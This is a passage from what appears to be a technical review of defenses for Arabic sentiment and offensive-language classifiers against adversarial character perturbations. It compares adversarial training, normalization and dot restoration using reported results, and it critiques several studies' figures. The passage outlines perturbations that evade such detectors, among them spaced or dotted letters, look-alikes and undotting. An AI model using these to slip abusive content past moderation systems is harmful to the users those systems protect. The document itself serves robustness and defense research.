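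| CAMeLBERT | 30.4% (+15.4) | 33.9% (+16.9) | 78.1% (+14.1) |
| mBERT | 55.7% (+10.7) | 57.4% (+9.4) | 80.4% (+15.4) |
| XLM-T | 73.0% (+8.0) | 79.1% (+6.1) | 88.4% (+8.4) |
| MARBERT | 95.7% (+1.7) | 89.6% (+3.6) | 98.8% (+1.8) |

On average, training on perturbed text recovered 23% of the accuracy lost to diacritics, 23% of that lost to look-alike letters, and 58% of that lost to phonetic changes. The diacritic test had 115 tweets, so MARBERT's gain there means it classified about two more tweets correctly.

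AraBERT's result on diacritics is consistent with most marked words staying unknown, and it is far below the 94% that deleting the diacritics would restore.

Look-alike letters need another explanation, because AraBERT's vocabulary contains all of them. The most likely explanation is that a word has so many possible misspellings that those in the training data seldom recur in the test data. The proverb in Alajmi and colleagues' example has 13 letters with look-alikes, so even if each had only one, there would be 2¹³ = 8,192 ways to write it.

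AraBERT and CAMeLBERT still score well below 50% on both diacritics and look-alike letters, which again suggests that the attack searched for changes that flipped the label or that the sample was unbalanced.

Training on perturbed text helped most against paraphrases, raising accuracy by an average of 40 points. A paraphrase consists of ordinary words, so the model can learn from it. But a single program, AraT5, produced all the paraphrases, so the classifiers may partly have learned patterns specific to its output.

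Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean text by about 1 to 2 points and increased training time by 25% to 40%. The paper does not report how many altered texts went into the training data, or whether the researchers ran new attacks on the retrained models.

### Offensive-language detectors after adversarial training

The Moroccan study *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Building Robust Offensive Language Detection* retrained GPT-4o mini and ArabianGPT on original and altered comments, then repeated the seven attacks that do not use a model's parameters. The table shows F1 before and after retraining, with the reported attack success rates in parentheses.

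| Attack | GPT-4o mini before | GPT-4o mini after | ArabianGPT before | ArabianGPT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots between letters | 0.85 (14.3%) | 0.89 (9.8%) | 0.77 (17.6%) | 0.86 (10.4%) |
| Spaces between letters | 0.85 (14.1%) | 0.88 (9.9%) | 0.77 (17.3%) | 0.86 (12.9%) |
| Keyboard neighbors | 0.78 (20.8%) | 0.86 (13.1%) | 0.77 (19.6%) | 0.84 (17.9%) |
| Vowels repeated | 0.87 (12.8%) | 0.90 (8.2%) | 0.80 (13.8%) | 0.88 (9.6%) |

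Across all seven attacks, the average success rate fell by about a third for GPT-4o mini, from 14.5% to 9.6%, and by a little over a quarter for ArabianGPT, from 15.5% to 11.2%.

Ouali and colleagues report an average increase of 20.89% in resistance to attacks, but give 32% in their conclusion. The 32% is close to the relative reductions in the success rates of attacks on the two models. The 20.89% seems to come from a comparison with success rates in other papers, on other models and often other tasks. The largest improvement in that comparison, 84 points against added suffixes, is measured from a rate of 91% in a paper on self-evaluation as a defense for language models. The table behind the comparison also lists a rate of 12.03% on paraphrases for the retrained GPT-4o mini, which is identical to Falcon Arabic's rate before any adversarial training. The change within each model is the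 sounder measure, and it is four or five percentage points.

Even that change may partly reflect a better detector in general. The paper reports that retraining raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.91 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.80 to 0.89 for ArabianGPT. It labels the new scores "Adv dataset", so it is not entirely clear whether they are for unaltered test comments. If they are, the altered copies also served as extra training data, and fewer of the errors under attack are due to the attack itself.

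Alshahrani and Aksoy combined adversarial training with two repair rules for their detector of hateful and offensive tweets. One rule rejoins letters separated by spaces, and the other turns digits inside words back into letters. They scored the detector by macro-averaged F1.

| Version | Hate speech, altered tweets | Offensive language, altered tweets | Hate speech, clean tweets | Offensive language, clean tweets |
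|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74% | 87% | 88% | 93% |
| After adversarial training | 78% | 88% | 86% | 92% |
| With repair rules added | 81% | 90% | – | – |

For offensive language, the two rules improved results twice as much as the training did. They might have helped more without retraining, but the study applied them only after it. The combined defense corrected over 80% of the errors from inserted spaces and 75% to 80% of those from substituted characters. Errors from deleted letters, swapped adjacent letters and back-translation were harder to correct, and neither rule applies to these changes.

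### Attacks absent from training

An attacker can choose a change the developer did not anticipate, so a test should include attacks that were not in the training data. None of the three studies reports such a test.

| Study | Attacks in training | Attacks in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Alajmi and colleagues | not listed | the original six |
| Ouali and colleagues | all 13 | seven of the 13 |
| Alshahrani and Aksoy | five | the same five |

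Alshahrani and Aksoy also tested the retrained model on the altered tweets they had made for the original model, whose probabilities they had used to choose which words to alter. Their result shows that the retrained model resists the old attack, but a new search against it might find other vulnerable words.

A leave-one-out test would fill the gap. The tester trains the classifier on every attack but one, measures accuracy under the omitted attack, and repeats this for each attack. The omitted attack should differ in kind from those in training. A model trained on deleted letters may well cope with swapped adjacent letters, since both break a word into unfamiliar fragments, but that would be little evidence that it can cope with undotting, which may produce unknown tokens.

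### Comparing the defenses

The clean-text figures below come from different models and tasks, so they give only a rough idea of how much each method reduces performance on clean text. The undotting figures apply when every text goes through the procedure.

| Defense | Changes it covers | Guarantee of the same label | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | diacritics, tatweel, presentation forms, listed look-alikes, common letter variants | yes, when the normalized strings match | very little computing; merging letters can change labels on clean text | misses any character or change without a rule |
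| Extended vocabulary | fully undotted text | no | a one-time edit | breaks partly undotted words into fragments |
| Undotting all text, undotted vocabulary | missing or swapped dots | yes, if only dots differ | about 6 points of sentiment F1 | merges different words |
| Undotting all text, then restoring dots | missing or swapped dots | yes, if only dots differ | about 2 points of sentiment F1 and a second model to run | chooses wrong dots or invents words |
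| Adversarial training | any change with examples in training | no | 1 to 2 points on clean text; 25% to 40% more training time | may not carry over to new attacks; cannot add missing vocabulary |

### An order for applying them

Normalization should come first because it takes little computation and undoes several changes completely. The steps that delete diacritics and tatweels, convert presentation forms and map look-alikes suit almost any sentiment or hate-speech classifier. A developer can add Alshahrani and Aksoy's rule for separated letters, and their rule for digits if it matches how the platform's users write. Developers need to test the merging of letter variants on clean text before using it.

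A developer should restore dots after cleaning up stray marks and foreign letters, because a restoration model works best on text without them. For sentiment classification, the evidence favors restoration, which should at first be applied only to posts with archaic letter shapes. For tasks that label every word, editing the vocabulary worked better. No one has compared the two methods on hate speech, where one wrongly restored word could hide an insult or create one, so a developer should test both on the platform's own posts.

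Adversarial training should come last, to handle the changes that normalization and dot restoration don't undo, such as typing errors, swapped consonants and spelling by sound. The training texts and their altered copies should first go through both steps, just as live posts do. Otherwise some training examples will contain diacritics that the classifier never receives in use, and none will contain the restoration model's mistakes.
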